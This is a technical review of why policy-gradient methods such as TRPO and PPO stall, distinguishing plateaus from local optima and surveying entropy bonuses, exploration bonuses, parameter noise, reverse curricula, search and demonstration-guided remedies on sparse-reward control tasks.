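The method's drawback is the size of the lottery. The button task has only nine joint positions, but its agents have 576 deterministic policies between them. The test problems are small and have known dynamics, and extending the method to large neural networks remains future work.

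### Planning before each update

Koren and colleagues also look ahead, but they let the agent choose the best action at each step instead of following one policy. Their update replaces $Q^\pi$ with $T^m Q^\pi$, where

$$TQ(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1}, b)\,\big]$$

and the average is over the states $s_{t+1}$ that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Applying $T$ once plans one more step with the best available action, and applying it $m$ times plans $m$ steps. The current policy's values count only after that. With $m = 0$, the method is the ordinary policy gradient.

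For policy gradient with tree search, every stationary point at search depth $m$ is provably also one at depth $m-1$, so deeper search can remove traps but never adds any. The worst stationary policy therefore never gets worse with depth, and at infinite depth only optimal policies remain. This holds even if the algorithm updates only the states it visits. The proof does not establish how deep a search a given problem needs, or whether a finite depth is always enough.

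Koren and colleagues' main test is a "ladder" of five states, where the agent starts at the left end and earns a reward only by moving right from the last state. From a policy that always moves left, the search needs a depth of four to escape. They call this starting policy a local maximum, but by the definition used here it is on a plateau. Its return is zero, the lowest possible, and giving "right" a small probability $\epsilon$ in all five states would raise it, though only in proportion to $\epsilon^5$.

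In a 10-by-10 grid with two traps near the start and a goal in the far corner, an agent trained with the ordinary gradient learned to avoid the traps by staying at the start, while agents trained with search of depth one or more found the goal. On a third problem, the deeper method's return fell for a few updates before overtaking the ordinary gradient's return, which rose at every update. On a random, densely connected problem with frequent rewards, the methods did about equally well.

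In all of these tests, the algorithm had an exact model of the environment. TRPO and PPO have no such model, and planning with a learned model would introduce that model's errors.

### Probing the surface at random

For a neural network on a robot task, nobody can write down the return as a formula, so Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) probe it by experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. They pick many random directions in parameter space, take a small step forward and an equal step backward along each, and measure how the return changes with each step.

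| Change after the two steps | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both negative in every direction | Local optimum |
| Both positive in some directions, both negative in others | Saddle point |
| Equal and opposite | Steady slope |
| Both close to zero | Flat region |

The same measurements separate slope from curvature. If the return rises by 3 going forward and falls by 1 going back, the slope adds 2 going forward and subtracts 2 going back, while upward curvature adds 1 in both directions.

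The test can mistake a saddle for a local optimum when there are many parameters. Suppose the return curves upward in one direction out of 1,000 and downward a hundredth as strongly in all the others. Only about one random direction in 600 would then show an increase. Ahmed and colleagues, who used policies with hundreds of parameters, argue that a rare uphill direction would hardly help a noisy algorithm anyway. That is a reasonable argument about why training stalls, but the point would still be a saddle.

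One experiment used exact gradients on a 5-by-5 grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. About 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward, and because the gradients were exact, sampling noise cannot have been the cause. Around one of these policies, the slope was negligible and the curvature was slightly negative in every sampled direction. This fits a local optimum, but the policy was nearly deterministic, and saturation also makes a surface very flat.

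The return dipped along the straight line between this policy and a good one. A curved path might avoid the dip, so the dip does not prove that a region of lower return separates the two policies.

### How randomness reshapes the surface

Ahmed and colleagues then trained Gaussian policies on three simulated robots, keeping each policy's standard deviation fixed. They used large batches so that a larger standard deviation would not help merely by reducing noise in the gradient. On the hopper and a two-legged walker, policies with larger standard deviations learned faster, and their final average rewards were two to eight times those of policies with a standard deviation of 0.1. On Half-Cheetah, final rewards were similar for every standard deviation.

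For one poor hopper policy with the action noise switched off, about 85% of the sampled directions had negative curvature and the rest were nearly flat, as one would expect near a local optimum. When the action noise had a standard deviation of 1, almost all the curvature was too small to distinguish from measurement noise, and the return rose steadily along the straight line from this policy to a much better one.

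Random actions can do this because they average the return over many nearby behaviors, which fills in narrow dips. Ahmed and colleagues found similar paths for some other pairs of hopper and walker policies, but none for Half-Cheetah. An algorithm would also have to find such a path, whereas Ahmed and colleagues knew its direction because they already had the better policy.

### The entropy bonus

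Many implementations keep a policy random by adding its entropy to the reward, multiplied by a temperature $\tau$. In the one-state problem, each parameter then changes in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\Big[r(a) - \tau\log\pi(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\big(r(b)-\tau\log\pi(b)\big)\Big].$$

The term $-\tau\log\pi(a)$ is largest for rare actions. At the point (0.01, 0.97, 0.02) in the three-action example, the ordinary gradient raises the runner-up's parameter about twelve times as fast as the best action's. Adding the term with $\tau = 0.1$ makes the best action's parameter rise about twice as fast as the runner-up's, so the best action starts to gain probability.

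Mei and colleagues, in their analysis of softmax convergence rates, proved that the bonus changes the speed of convergence even with exact gradients. Without it, the gap to the best return cannot shrink faster than $1/t$. With it, the gap to the best *regularized* return shrinks exponentially. But the regularized problem has a different solution, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it looks like this:

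| Temperature | Probability of best action | Probability of worst action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 18% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.009% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | about $10^{-37}$% | 1.00 |

A low temperature almost removes the bias, but it also weakens the convergence guarantee, because the proven rate depends on the probability of the least likely action. At a temperature of 0.1, convergence is still exponential but can be slow, since the guaranteed reduction in parameter error is less than 0.01% per update.

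Lowering the temperature during training is the usual compromise. In Ahmed and colleagues' grid, it reduced the share of runs that ended at the smaller reward from about 25% to zero. Mei and colleagues proved that using the bonus first and then switching it off works for one-state problems with exact gradients, but they left open whether gradually lowering the temperature works in problems with many states.

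The entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities, so an action the agent has tried a million times earns the same bonus as an untried one with the same probability. The bonus therefore does not direct the agent to states it has never visited. Mei and colleagues write that the resulting exploration ignores what the agent does not yet know. On the chain with $H = 20$, a uniform policy already has maximum entropy in every state, yet it almost never reaches the reward.

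### How well TRPO and PPO follow the surface

An algorithm can fail to find an uphill direction even when the surface has one. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues compared the gradient estimates of TRPO and PPO with a "true" gradient computed from 10 million state-action pairs. Standard implementations use about 2,000 pairs per update. On a simulated humanoid, the estimates were poorly correlated with the true gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The estimates got worse as training went on, yet the agents kept improving.

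More data can correct errors of this kind, but it takes a lot. If an estimate from 2,000 independent samples had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient, 200,000 samples would raise it to about 0.7. The original TRPO experiments used far larger batches, so their gradient estimates were probably much more accurate.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the surrogate objective with the true return, using a million state-action pairs to measure the return at each point. Early in training, the two surfaces roughly agreed. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more data per update, TRPO's steps matched the true return much more closely. PPO's steps still consistently lowered the return, so sampling noise alone does not explain its errors.

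The return surface looked jagged when measured with few episodes and fairly smooth when measured with many, so a plot of the surface can look rugged because of measurement noise.

### Better policies close to the path

Zhang, Deb and Mueller (2025), in *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space*, looked for policies that PPO had missed. They took ten checkpoints from a single round of training, fitted a Gaussian distribution to their parameters, sampled 100 new policies from it and tested each one for 1,000 episodes. On all five robots they examined, some of these nearby policies did better than the checkpoints.

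The paper's method, ExploRLer, uses this during training. Every ten rounds, it searches the gaps between recent checkpoints by moving candidate policies away from the ones it already has. It tests 20 candidates for three episodes each and continues training from the best one. The table shows the average best return over four runs.

| Task | PPO | PPO with ExploRLer | TRPO | TRPO with ExploRLer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
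| Hopper | 2,234 | 3,318 | 556 | 1,060 |
| Walker | 3,647 | 3,762 | 3,264 | 3,778 |
| Humanoid | 547 | 739 | 569 | 687 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,237 | 2,262 | 2,589 | 2,748 |
| Ant | 4,434 | 4,574 | 3,614 | 3,653 |

With ExploRLer, PPO's gain on the hopper is large, and the results varied much less between runs. On Half-Cheetah and Ant, the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. ExploRLer uses far more experience than plain PPO. Its tests add an average of six episodes per round, which is nearly twelve times the 512 steps that PPO collects in a round if each episode runs its full 1,000 steps. On Ant, a round took 75 seconds instead of 4. With that much extra data, plain PPO might have improved its gradient estimates.

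### What it takes to call a run trapped

These findings make a flat learning curve weaker evidence of a local optimum. If better policies lie a short distance from PPO's path, its updates may be missing them. Because that distance is not arbitrarily small, a shallow peak could still lie between the checkpoints and the better policies.

Whether a policy is at a local optimum also depends on how random its actions are when its return is measured. The poor hopper policy seemed to be at a local optimum when it acted without noise, but not when its actions were highly random. An algorithm that trains a random policy climbs the return surface for that amount of randomness, so a test of the noise-free policy may find a local optimum that the algorithm never encountered.

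A more direct check is to restart from the stuck policy with much larger batches. If TRPO then improves with small steps, poor gradient estimates were keeping it stuck. The check is less informative for PPO, because its surrogate objective can favor updates that don't improve the return, even with plenty of data.

Sparse rewards make this check much harder because even a very large batch may contain no reward, as on the chain. Every small change to the policy then appears to make no difference, although the true return still has a slope.

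## Experiments with TRPO on sparse-reward control tasks

TRPO trains simulated robots well when they earn reward for every step forward. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared TRPO with seven other learning algorithms on 31 simulated tasks, with five runs per task. In four "hierarchical" tasks, a robot had to learn both how to move and where to go, either to collect food and avoid bombs or to find the goal in a maze. The table shows the average return over all of training, which lasted 500 updates of 50,000 steps each.

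| Task | Main reward | Random policy | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Forward speed at every step | −1.7 | 96.0 |
| Ant | Forward speed at every step | 13.4 | 730.2 |
| Half-Cheetah | Forward speed at every step | −90.8 | 1,914.0 |
| Swimmer, food | 1 per food item, −1 per bomb | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant, food | 1 per food item, −1 per bomb | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| Swimmer, maze | 1 for reaching the goal | 0.0 | 0.0 |
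| Ant, maze | 1 for reaching the goal | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The swimmer and the ant appear in both halves of the table, so TRPO can clearly control them. But in the food and maze tasks, the robot earns nothing until it learns to move and then happens to reach something. All eight algorithms did poorly on these tasks, even after an extensive search for good settings. TRPO's ant lost less than one acting randomly in the food task, so it seems to have learned to avoid penalties without learning to collect food.

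This comparison can't show that sparse reward caused the failure, because the hierarchical tasks are also harder in other ways. The robot has to steer and interpret range sensors.

Duan and colleagues use the term "local optima" mostly for tasks with frequent rewards. Their walking robots lose reward for effort and score poorly if they fall, so early in training a robot may do best by staying where it is or diving slowly forward. In their version of Mountain Car, the reward at each step is the car's height minus 1, and they describe staying at the point closest to the target as locally optimal until the car first gets out of the valley.

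TRPO did not get stuck on the mountain-car task. A car parked just below the target height of 0.6 for all 500 steps would score about −200, whereas TRPO averaged −61.7 over training, the best result of any algorithm. On the two-legged walker, REINFORCE averaged 507 against TRPO's 1,194, and its policies tended to jump forward and fall over. Duan and colleagues found that REINFORCE sometimes changed the policy a great deal in one step, even at a low learning rate, and suggest that this led it to local optima. TRPO had the same reward and network, so controlling the step size was enough to avoid those local optima.

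### Removing the frequent rewards

A fairer test of sparse reward keeps the robot and changes only what it earns. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, did this with three of the benchmark's tasks:

- In MountainCar, the car earns 1 when it escapes the valley on the right.
- In CartPoleSwingup, a cart has to swing up a hanging pole, and earns 1 whenever the pole is within about 37 degrees of upright.
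- In HalfCheetah, the runner earns 1 when it is more than five units forward of its start.

Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, each update used 5,000 steps, and each method had 10 runs per task. Plain TRPO almost never reached the goal in any of the three tasks. It had done well on all of them in the benchmark with frequent rewards, but that benchmark used batches ten times as large.

VIME adds a bonus for learning about the environment. The agent trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Instead of a single value for each weight of this network, it keeps a probability distribution, which represents its current belief. If $q_t(w)$ is the belief about the weights $w$ before a step and $q_{t+1}(w)$ the belief after it, the agent trains on the reward

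$$r'_t = r_t + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{t+1}(w)\,\|\,q_t(w)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The KL divergence measures how far the step changed the agent's belief, which is the information it gained.

Calculating the exact belief would take too long, so VIME gives every weight its own Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation. After each step, it estimates how the new observation would shift these Gaussians, computes the divergence between the old and new versions, and divides the result by a typical value from recent episodes. If a step moves one weight's mean by half a standard deviation and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, that weight adds 0.125 to the divergence. In a familiar situation, the mean might move by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, which adds 0.00125. The bonus therefore shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a part of the environment.

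TRPO with this bonus (VIME) reached the goal in most runs. On MountainCar, Houthooft and colleagues also plotted the states the agents visited. With plain TRPO, these states formed a compact ball around the center, as a random walk would, while with VIME they spread much more widely. The strength of the bonus, $\eta$, mattered only at the extremes. A very small value gave the same results as plain TRPO, and a very large one made the agent prioritize exploration over the goal.

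A simpler bonus, equal to the size of the network's prediction error, did not work well. VIME made promising progress on SwimmerGather, the swimmer's food task, where every method in the benchmark had failed.

These results show that a bonus helped TRPO, but not that it helped by supplying information. Any bonus that varies from state to state gives TRPO a gradient to follow when every reward is zero, and that might be enough on an easy enough task.

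### Testing the tasks with a random bonus

In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) ran TRPO on Houthooft and colleagues' three sparse tasks, on SwimmerGather, and on a new task in which a swimmer earns 1 plus its speed whenever it is at least two units from the origin. They ran each method 10 times per task, with episodes of up to 500 steps. Each update used 5,000 steps, or 50,000 for SwimmerGather.

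Plain TRPO's median and upper-quartile scores were zero on all five tasks. With 10 runs, an upper quartile of zero means at most two runs scored above zero at any point in training.

Achiam and Sastry tested two bonuses of their own. Both use a network that predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state. The first bonus is *surprisal*, the negative log probability that the network gave to what actually happened:

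$$r' = r - \eta \log P_\phi(s'|s,a),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. Suppose the network predicts a velocity of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Apart from a term that depends only on the spread, a velocity of 0.1 then adds 0.5 to the surprisal and a velocity of 0.3 adds 4.5.

The second bonus is *learning progress*, the amount by which the latest $k$ rounds of training raised the log probability of the same transition:

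$$r' = r + \eta\,\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s'|s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s'|s,a)},$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the network's predictions before and after those rounds.

In theory, learning progress is safer than surprisal because it fades to zero once the network has nothing more to learn. If part of the environment is random, its surprisal stays high however well the network learns, so an agent could keep seeking out noise. The five control tasks contain no such randomness, however, and Achiam and Sastry argue that surprisal helps exploration long before the network is fully trained.

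The researchers scaled both bonuses to average at most 0.001 per step on most tasks, or about 0.5 over a full episode. A bonus this small can still steer TRPO, because TRPO scales its step to the KL limit regardless of the gradient's size. Until the agent finds a reward, the bonus is the only consistent signal it gets.

Surprisal did well on all five tasks. Learning progress with $k = 1$ succeeded on CartPoleSwingup and HalfCheetah but did badly on MountainCar and the swimmer. On MountainCar, the network learned the car's simple motion so quickly that the bonus dropped to exactly zero before it had helped.

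The most informative experiment was a control in which the network kept its random initial weights throughout, so its surprisal did not depend on what the agent had seen before. TRPO with this random bonus solved MountainCar but failed on most of the other tasks.

A likely explanation is that an untrained network tends to predict values near zero everywhere, and surprisal grows with the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states. The random bonus would then reward the agent for reaching extreme positions and speeds. That is close to a useful shaping reward for a car that must build up speed, but it gives a two-legged runner no guidance on how to coordinate six joints.

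Success on MountainCar is therefore weak evidence that an exploration method works, because a method can succeed there by pushing the car around, even if it cannot seek out new states. The control does not undermine the results on most of the other tasks, where an agent did well only if its network learned. It also does not change the finding that plain TRPO usually fails on MountainCar.

Agents sometimes found the reward but still did not learn a good policy. On CartPoleSwingup, agents with surprisal or learning progress got stuck in "locally optimal policies" more often than agents with VIME, and their median scores were lower. Achiam and Sastry do not describe these policies. The pole may have kept spinning, regularly collecting reward as it passed through the rewarded arc, which covers about a fifth of the circle. Slowing the pole slightly might not be enough to balance it.

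On HalfCheetah, by contrast, both new bonuses solved the task faster than VIME. Surprisal roughly matched VIME's median on SwimmerGather after 1,000 updates, but the VIME figure comes from only two runs.

### Counting states and changing the weights

Other researchers found that simpler aids could also get TRPO started. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, gave the agent a bonus for being in states it had seldom visited. In a continuous environment, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so they grouped similar states together. Their method, called SimHash, compares each state with a set of random directions and records only a plus or minus for each one. States with the same string of signs share a counter $n$, and the bonus is

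$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\beta$ sets its size. A group's hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as its first. These counters give TRPO a rough version of the record that E3 and R-MAX keep on the chain.

Over five runs per task, plain TRPO failed completely on MountainCar, CartPoleSwingup, HalfCheetah and SwimmerGather. TRPO with the counting bonus reached the goal in all four. It was about as good as VIME on MountainCar, better on SwimmerGather and worse on HalfCheetah. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent must visit a new state before it can receive the bonus for it, so the method still relies on undirected exploration at the start.

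*Clustered Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the opposite result on MountainCar. Plain TRPO learned to reach the goal, but TRPO with a hash-based bonus had not by the end of training. The paper attributes this failure to new states distracting the agent from the goal. The contradiction is another reason not to rely on MountainCar, where small differences in the set-up seem to determine which method does better.

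Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, left the reward unchanged and added noise to the policy's weights at the start of each episode, keeping the noise fixed until the end. The agent therefore responds the same way each time it meets the same state during an episode, so it can keep pushing in one direction for many steps. For TRPO, they scaled the noise to keep the altered policy within the KL limit.

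In five runs per task, TRPO learned much more consistently with this noise on three sparse-reward tasks. These runs used no bonus, so plain TRPO's action noise must have been part of the problem. On SparseHalfCheetah, however, DDPG found the reward but never learned a successful policy from it, much as can happen in the deadlock on the one-dimensional task.

Plappert and colleagues caution that adding noise to the weights does not guarantee better exploration. The noise worked very well on a chain of states where the best policy always moves right, but they expect it to work less well when each state needs a different action. Random weights can easily produce a policy that always moves right, but they are much less likely to produce one that makes twenty different correct choices.

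These studies are closer to repeated uses of one test than to independent replications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Houthooft, Chen, Duan, Schulman and Abbeel each worked on several of them, and the sparse tasks come from the same software package.

### An oracle that TRPO trained

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) used more runs, 25 per method, and got a milder result. It tested TRPO on three tasks that gave the agent no useful signal until it succeeded: Mountain Car, Acrobot and a sparse version of CartPole.

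Their own learner had help from an *oracle*, an estimate $\hat V$ of how valuable each state is to an expert. The learner uses this estimate as a potential for reward shaping and adds up the shaped rewards over only the next $k$ steps. If the oracle gave the exact optimal values, $k = 1$ would be enough, since the best action would immediately look best. With an oracle that is off by $\epsilon$, looking only one step ahead can cost up to a constant times $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For larger $k$, the loss is at most a constant times

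$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\epsilon.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the coefficient of $\epsilon$ falls from 99 at $k = 1$ to about 1.5 at $k = 50$.

The learner with the oracle generally did better than TRPO. The gap was especially clear on Acrobot when Sun and colleagues cut the episodes to 200 steps, which makes a random policy less likely to ever succeed. With $k$ set to 50 or 100, their learner did significantly better than TRPO and learned faster.

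But the oracle came from TRPO itself. Sun and colleagues trained TRPO until it converged, recorded its behavior and fitted $\hat V$ to the recordings. TRPO must therefore have produced at least one policy good enough to learn from, so on these tasks it was slow or unreliable, not permanently stuck. The comparison also favors the new learner, because the learning curves don't include the experience used to train the expert.

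Sun and colleagues also tested TRPO with the oracle's shaping but without a shortened horizon, on a group of continuous tasks that included two sparse ones. This still improved on plain TRPO. Full potential-based shaping leaves the exact policy gradient and every local optimum unchanged, so the benefit must have come from better estimates of which actions were good. This suggests that poor estimates were slowing plain TRPO down.

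### A maze in which the policy stops exploring

The studies so far record whether TRPO succeeded, but not how the policy changed when it failed. In *Multi-Path Policy Optimization*, Pan, Cai and Huang (2020) tracked the policy's entropy in a 21-by-21-cell maze. The agent starts in the lower left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the lower right corner, on the other side of a wall. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and training lasted a million steps.

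TRPO could fail to reach the goal, and its policy's entropy fell quickly. The agent spent most of its time on the left side of the maze.

In a run that finds no reward, real advantages cannot explain such a fall in entropy. The most likely cause is that TRPO took full-size steps in response to small errors in the value network. Pan and colleagues did not test this. They attribute the fall simply to optimizing the policy, and their curves average over several runs, some of which may have found the goal.

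Another experiment trained a group of TRPO policies and picked the best one. If lock-in were just bad luck, this should have helped. The group searched a larger area but still did not find the goal consistently.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the policies shared a value network and a total of a million steps. With eight policies, the number Pan and colleagues chose for their method, each would get 125,000 steps, or 25 updates of 5,000 steps. Eight runs of a million steps each would have been a much better test.

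The proposed method also keeps a group of policies, but trains only one at a time. Before each update, it picks the policy with the best combination of past return (weighted 90%) and entropy (10%). When all returns are zero, it chooses by entropy alone, so it switches from a policy that has become too predictable to one that is still random. This method always reached the goal after about 600,000 steps. Since every method had the same amount of experience, the result supports the idea that loss of randomness kept TRPO from reaching the goal.

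### Why one study reports zero and another 239

Outside the maze, Pan and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with Achiam and Sastry's. At the end of training, Pan and colleagues' plain TRPO averaged 239 on CartPoleSwingup and 639 on a sparse HalfCheetah, while Achiam and Sastry's median was zero on both. For CartPoleSwingup, the two studies used the same reward rule, batch size, discount factor and KL limit.

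The code is one possible reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three implementations of TRPO on ordinary tasks with frequent rewards, using the same type of network and averaging five runs.

| TRPO implementation | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, 2015 | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| Duan and colleagues, 2016 | 834 | 1,303 |
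| Schulman and colleagues, 2017 | 205 | 2,828 |

Achiam and Sastry used the 2016 code, which scored about half as high as the other implementations on Hopper. If the choice of implementation can affect scores this much when reward is plentiful, it could easily determine whether an agent ever finds a sparse reward.

The random seed also affects TRPO's results. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on Half-Cheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups. Achiam and Sastry saw similar variation on the Atari game *Freeway*, where the agent scores only when it gets all the way across. Only six of their ten plain TRPO runs ever found a reward.

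Luck alone is unlikely to explain the zeros, though. If a run had a 50% chance of success on some task, the chance of two or fewer successes in ten runs would be only about 5%. At a success rate of 30%, it would be 38%. The result on a single task in Achiam and Sastry's study could therefore come from a version of TRPO that occasionally succeeds, but probably not from one that usually does.

Episode length could account for much of the gap on HalfCheetah. If each step past the threshold earns 1, as in the VIME version, a score of 639 requires more than 639 steps, so Pan and colleagues must have used longer episodes than the 500 steps in the earlier studies. For an agent that drifts at random, the typical distance grows with the square root of time. If the target is four standard deviations away after 500 steps, it is only 2.8 away after 1,000, and the agent is more than 70 times as likely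 to be past it at the end of the episode.

**Batch size** affects how many updates TRPO makes between successes. A batch of 5,000 steps holds only ten full episodes. If an untrained policy reaches the reward once in 1,000 episodes, about 1% of such batches contain a success, compared with about 10% of batches of 50,000 steps. Larger batches don't give the agent more attempts for the same total experience, but they do mean fewer updates between successes, so meaningless updates have fewer chances to reduce the policy's randomness. Duan and colleagues and Achiam and Sastry both used 50,000 steps per update on SwimmerGather, and plain TRPO still failed.

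**The initial amount of action noise** may matter most. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which draws on more than 250,000 experiments in five continuous-control environments, lists the importance of the initial action distribution among its surprising findings. The effect could be much stronger when reward is sparse, as in the rough calculation for Continuous Mountain Car. Plappert and colleagues used three times as much action noise for DDPG on their sparse tasks as on their dense ones.

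The zeros come from a particular implementation, run at a particular noise level with short episodes and small batches. They are good evidence that TRPO can fail completely when reward is sparse, but Pan and colleagues' scores show that it doesn't always fail on CartPoleSwingup or HalfCheetah.

### Plateau or local optimum

In most of the failures in these experiments, the policy is on a plateau. In MountainCar, CartPoleSwingup, HalfCheetah, the sparse swimmer task and the maze, the agent can earn a positive reward or nothing, so zero is the lowest possible return and a policy that earns it cannot be at a peak. Pan and colleagues write that TRPO and PPO can converge to "bad local optima" when rewards are sparse, but that description is wrong for most of these failures.

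The successful remedies are consistent with this interpretation. VIME, surprisal and the counting bonus add rewards that provide a gradient where the original return is flat. Noise in the weights doesn't change the reward, but it varies the agent's behavior enough to reach regions where the return does have a gradient.

The food tasks are different because bombs carry a penalty. A robot that has learned to move but not to tell food from bombs gains nothing on average by moving around, and any additional penalty would make staying still the better choice. The reward is deceptive as well as sparse, and a policy that scores zero could be a local optimum.

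The agents trained on CartPoleSwingup with an exploration bonus are the most likely in these studies to have reached a true local optimum, because they had found the reward and were earning some of it. But they were trained on the sum of the reward and the bonus, so a policy could be at a peak of that sum without being at a peak of the original return. Nobody restarted the stuck policies with larger batches or measured how the objective varied around them.

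Some other evidence for local optima is indirect. Plappert and colleagues found that adding noise to the policy's weights made TRPO's results on a dense walking task vary less from run to run, and took this as a sign that the noise helps the policy escape local optima. But faster progress across a plateau would also reduce the variation. Their clearest example is DDPG on the standard Half-Cheetah task, where agents with other kinds of noise learned to flip onto their backs and wriggle forward. Agents with noise in their weights began the same way but soon found something better. This shows that more varied behavior can get past the wriggling policy, but it doesn't show whether that policy was a local optimum.

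### How much has changed since

These experiments date from 2016 to 2020, and experimenters can now run far more episodes per update. If an untrained policy reaches the reward once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of ten episodes has about a 0.1% chance of containing a success, while a batch of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Some tasks that TRPO failed to solve in 2016 may therefore be easy for it today.

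More computing power helps little when the odds of finding the reward shrink exponentially, as on the chain. Kaddour's 2026 PPO runs still failed on ten-symbol sequences, where the reward has the same structure. Cho and Tran (2026) are less optimistic about parameter noise than Plappert and colleagues' TRPO results would suggest.

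## What frees a stuck policy, and what that shows about the cause

If a remedy changes only one thing and frees a stuck policy, that is evidence about what was holding the policy back. Remedies for sparse reward mostly change one factor in the policy gradient, either how often the policy visits useful states or how much the outcomes of its actions differ. With a deceptive reward, the gradient is already large, so a remedy has to outweigh it.

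### Starting near the goal

The most direct way to change which states a policy visits is to start episodes in states it cannot yet reach by itself. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, using TRPO to train simulated robots backward from the goal.

1. From a known goal state (in later rounds, from the current start states), take random actions for 50 steps at a time until there are 10,000 stored states.
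2. Pick 200 of these as new start states, and add 100 from earlier rounds so that the policy doesn't forget them.
3. Train the policy from these start states with TRPO.
4. Keep the start states from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

The last step selects states where outcomes differ. If an episode earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its return has variance $p(1-p)$. This variance is at least 0.09 within the chosen range, but only about 0.001 if the policy succeeds once in 1,000 tries. A batch from the chosen states therefore almost always contains both successes and failures to compare.

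On the chain with $H = 20$, an untrained agent that starts next to the reward has a one-in-four chance of earning it on the first move. Once it has learned that move, starting one state further back requires only one new correct choice. The agent therefore solves twenty easy problems instead of one with odds of $4^{-20}$. Florensa and colleagues assume that random actions can lead from the goal to every start state and back again. That assumption fails on this chain because an agent that reaches the last state stays there, so the method would need to be modified.

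The main comparison for the reverse method was TRPO trained from start states spread evenly around the goal, with the same algorithm, reward and test. In one task, a robot arm had to place a ring on a peg, and in another it had to insert a key into a lock and turn it. With evenly spread starts, the arm succeeded in about 10% of ring trials and 2% of key trials, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was very close to its final position. With the reverse method, it succeeded from a wide range of distant starts.

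Evenly spread starts already provide the coverage that the convergence theorems require, and about 14% of the ring task's sampled start states had the ring on the peg. TRPO therefore received some reward but failed to build on its early successes. A possible reason comes from a maze experiment in which some TRPO policies learned to reach the goal from only one side. Florensa and colleagues explain that an early batch may contain just a few successes, all from the same side, and the network then moves in that direction everywhere. The theorems rule out this kind of error because they assume exact gradients and separate parameters for each state.

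Concentrating on starts with mixed outcomes accounted for only part of the benefit. When Florensa and colleagues moved the starts outward without selecting them by success rate, the policy learned more slowly but still did better than with evenly spread starts.

The method depends on being able to start an episode in any state, which is easy in a simulator and hard on a real robot. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) takes the start states from demonstrations instead of random walks, but this still requires resetting the agent to them.

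### Searching first, then training

Another approach is to find one success by search and use it to choose a better starting policy. Morere and colleagues did this with R3L, which builds a tree of states the agent has reached. At each step, it picks a random point in the state space, finds the nearest state in the tree, resets the simulator to that state, tries one action and adds the resulting state to the tree. Because the random points cover the whole space, the tree keeps growing into parts the agent has not yet visited.

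The search does not use the gradient, so a flat return cannot slow it down. Morere and colleagues proved that, if a solution exists, the probability of not having found one after $k$ steps is at most $ae^{-bk}$ for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. The constant $b$ can be very small in tasks with many state dimensions, so this bound does not ensure a quick search.

The search was quick on simple tasks. It reached the flag in Mountain Car after an average of 896 steps over 20 runs, less than a fifth of a single 5,000-step TRPO batch. It took 15,422 steps on Acrobot and 17,503 on a cart-pole swing-up task. These searches used the goal as their target point 5% of the time. Without this hint, Mountain Car took 929 steps and the swing-up task 23,456, so knowing the goal helped but was not essential.

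Morere and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate the successful paths and refined it with TRPO. Across ten random seeds per task, this method generally learned faster and ended with higher returns than TRPO alone or TRPO with VIME's information bonus. The improvement was especially clear in the worst quarter of runs. TRPO can therefore improve a policy on these tasks once the policy earns some reward, and it usually fails before that point.

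DDPG started from the same kind of imitation policy, but its return fell sharply before recovering, which shows that unstable updates can degrade a good starting policy.

Unlike ordinary TRPO, the search can return to any state in the tree without repeating the steps that led there. This advantage was not essential in the valley, where the reward-blind search of Colas and colleagues also succeeded in every trial without such resets.

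### Using demonstrations as guidance

If examples of reasonable behavior already exist, the agent does not have to find the first success itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2022) introduced LOGO, which adds a second step to each TRPO update. After the TRPO step, LOGO moves the new policy as close as possible to the demonstrator's policy within a separate KL limit. The limit starts large and shrinks during training, so the policy can eventually do better than the demonstrator.

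LOGO's guidance step minimizes the policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator, which provides a signal even when every reward is zero. Rengarajan and colleagues report that LOGO, trained with sparse rewards on simulated robots, performed nearly as well as an algorithm trained with frequent rewards. They also used LOGO on a real wheeled robot.

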